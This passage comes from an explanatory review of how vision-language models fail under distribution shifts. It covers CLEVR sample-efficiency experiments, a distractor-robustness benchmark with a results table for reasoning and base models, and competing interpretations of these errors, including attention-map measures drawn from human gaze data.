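Mouselinos and colleagues also asked how many examples a model would need to stop making such errors. They restricted the objects to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, which gives 49² = 2,401 arrangements of two objects and 49³ = 117,649 arrangements of three. They trained models on some arrangements and tested them on the others. The models needed more examples as the number of objects and question steps grew. A learner that had picked up a general rule for "left of" should need few extra examples when a third object appears, so the result suggests that the models were partly memorizing arrangements. This evidence is limited, because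 a learner that does eventually find the rule could also need more examples for harder questions.

### Distracting details and longer reasoning

Unlike CLEVR scenes, real pictures contain things that can distract a model from the question. Newer models have more chances to be distracted because many of them write out a long series of steps before answering. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this written reasoning makes models more reliable.

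The test set started from 800 pictures and their questions, mostly mathematical ones, taken from three existing tests. People designed the first 100 distractors by hand. A language model then used these as examples to plan distractors for the remaining pictures, and an image generator drew them in. Each distractor had to be meaningful, true and irrelevant to the question, so that the right answer stayed the same. It could also suggest a plausible wrong answer. People checked every result and kept 506 items.

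Most of the models in the table are grouped into families, each with its base model listed first and versions with extra training in written reasoning below it. For the pictures with distractors, the last column gives the share of wrong answers in which the model's output mentioned the distractor.

| Model | Original picture | With distractor | Drop | Wrong answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
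| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 39.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 35.2% |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 44.0% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 32.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 43.8% |
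| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 53.4% |

All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their base models when Sun and colleagues added distractors. On average, the share of their accuracy that the reasoning models kept was about five percentage points smaller than the base models' share. On the same 506 questions with ordinary damage to the pictures, such as noise and blur, the reasoning models kept a slightly larger share on average than the base models. The two results should have been similar if the distractors had only made the pictures harder to see.

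This is some of the best evidence that an error can arise after a model has seen what it needs. However, the image generator redrew each picture to add the distractor, and the people who checked that the rest was intact could have missed small changes. Redrawing the pictures without adding anything would measure the effect of such changes and make the evidence stronger.

Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors often enter a model's reasoning and lead it to the wrong answer, but their evidence doesn't show that the distractors cause the errors. They note that every model mentions the distractor more often in its wrong answers than in its right ones (53.4% against 9.1% for GPT-5). However, a model may simply describe more of the picture when a question is hard for it. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct mentioned the distractor and answered wrongly on 8.3% of the questions, yet its accuracy fell by only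 1.2 points. Unless the distractors also corrected many of its other answers, most of those errors would have occurred anyway. Vision-R1 mentioned the distractor as often as its base model overall (19.0%) but lost almost twice as much accuracy.

Longer written reasoning seems to reduce errors on some questions and add them on others. On two sets of mathematical problems with undamaged pictures, Vision-R1 scored 59.5 and its base model 46.6, but the other four models in that family gained less than four points. On the pictures with distractors, only MMR1 did better than its base model. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking gave 13 fewer correct answers than the Instruct version out of 506, a difference small enough to be partly luck. Similarly, in *OODBench*, asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on one set of unusual images and lowered it on another.

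This evidence does not isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the reasoning models were also trained differently from their base models, and that training may have changed how they treat details in a picture. A fairer comparison would have one model write more or fewer steps about the same pictures. The existing comparison also includes no models from after 2025.

### Three readings of the same errors

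Some researchers take failure under a shift as a sign that a model can't reason. Mouselinos and colleagues come close to this view when they write that their results cast doubt on whether models trained only on data can reason without exploiting biases. The best argument for this view is that rules are general. Someone who understands "left of" still understands it after a cube moves, so a model that doesn't must have learned something narrower. The errors of the model that received CLEVR scenes as data support this argument, because they can't come from misperceiving an image. So do the failures of models that could answer two questions separately but not when *VQA-LOL* joined them with "and".

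Supporters of this argument sometimes overstate it. It shows that the rule a model has learned fails in some cases, which is brittleness in the sense used here, but a model that answers correctly in nearly all of thousands of random arrangements has learned more than a list of examples. The argument is also hard to apply to AdVQA and AVQA, because their photographs are crowded and nobody has checked whether the models detected the relevant objects.

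A rival view is that the models fail mainly because they misperceive images or lack knowledge. This view has the most direct support from experiments on photographs. A model given a correct list of the objects in an image no longer loses accuracy on rare answers, and a model that can read text in images beats larger models on AdVQA. The view also explains why AdVQA and AVQA workers so often asked about small print, half-hidden objects and crowds. If it is right, better cameras, better image encoders and more varied training pictures should remove most of the errors without any change in how models reason.

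Models don't always use what they see, which is a problem for the view that their errors lie in seeing, reading and counting. In the rectangle experiment by Vo and colleagues, the image encoder's output distinguished four from five far more reliably than the model's answers did. One could call this a failure of reasoning, though the task requires only a count and no chain of steps. The distractors that Sun and colleagues added raise a similar problem, because the picture still contained the information a model needed.

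According to a more cautious view, accuracy alone can't show whether a model's reasoning is at fault, because a model can answer correctly without reasoning, or reason well and still be marked wrong. Random answers drawn with inverted frequencies beat serious methods on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, and a text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays it never received. Conversely, a model that reasons correctly from a misread sign gets no credit, and neither does one that answers "kite" when the reference answer is "kites".

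People's errors support this caution. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) recorded where people looked while answering questions about pictures. One question required finding a pair of jeans, then the girl wearing them, then the bag to her left. People who answered correctly looked at all three, while some who answered wrongly were drawn to a conspicuous skirt. Those people had started from the wrong object, so their errors don't show that they couldn't reason.

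Chen and colleagues use this idea to measure something other than the answer. They break each question into steps such as finding an object, checking an attribute or comparing two things, and record which regions of the picture matter at each step. They then rescale a map of a person's or model's attention,

A*(x) = (A(x) − μ) / σ

where A(x) is the attention at point x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole picture. The score for a region is the average of A* inside it. A score of zero means that the region got no more attention than the average part of the picture. If a model's score is high for the jeans and the girl but low for the bag, its search probably broke down at the last step. Looking at an object doesn't guarantee using it correctly, so the measure can locate an error of attention better than an error of logic.

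An accuracy score can be evidence about reasoning, depending on which other causes of error the experiment has ruled out. The cautious view goes too far if it implies otherwise. Mouselinos and colleagues gave a model the exact contents of a scene, so accuracy alone was enough to show that something other than visual perception had failed.
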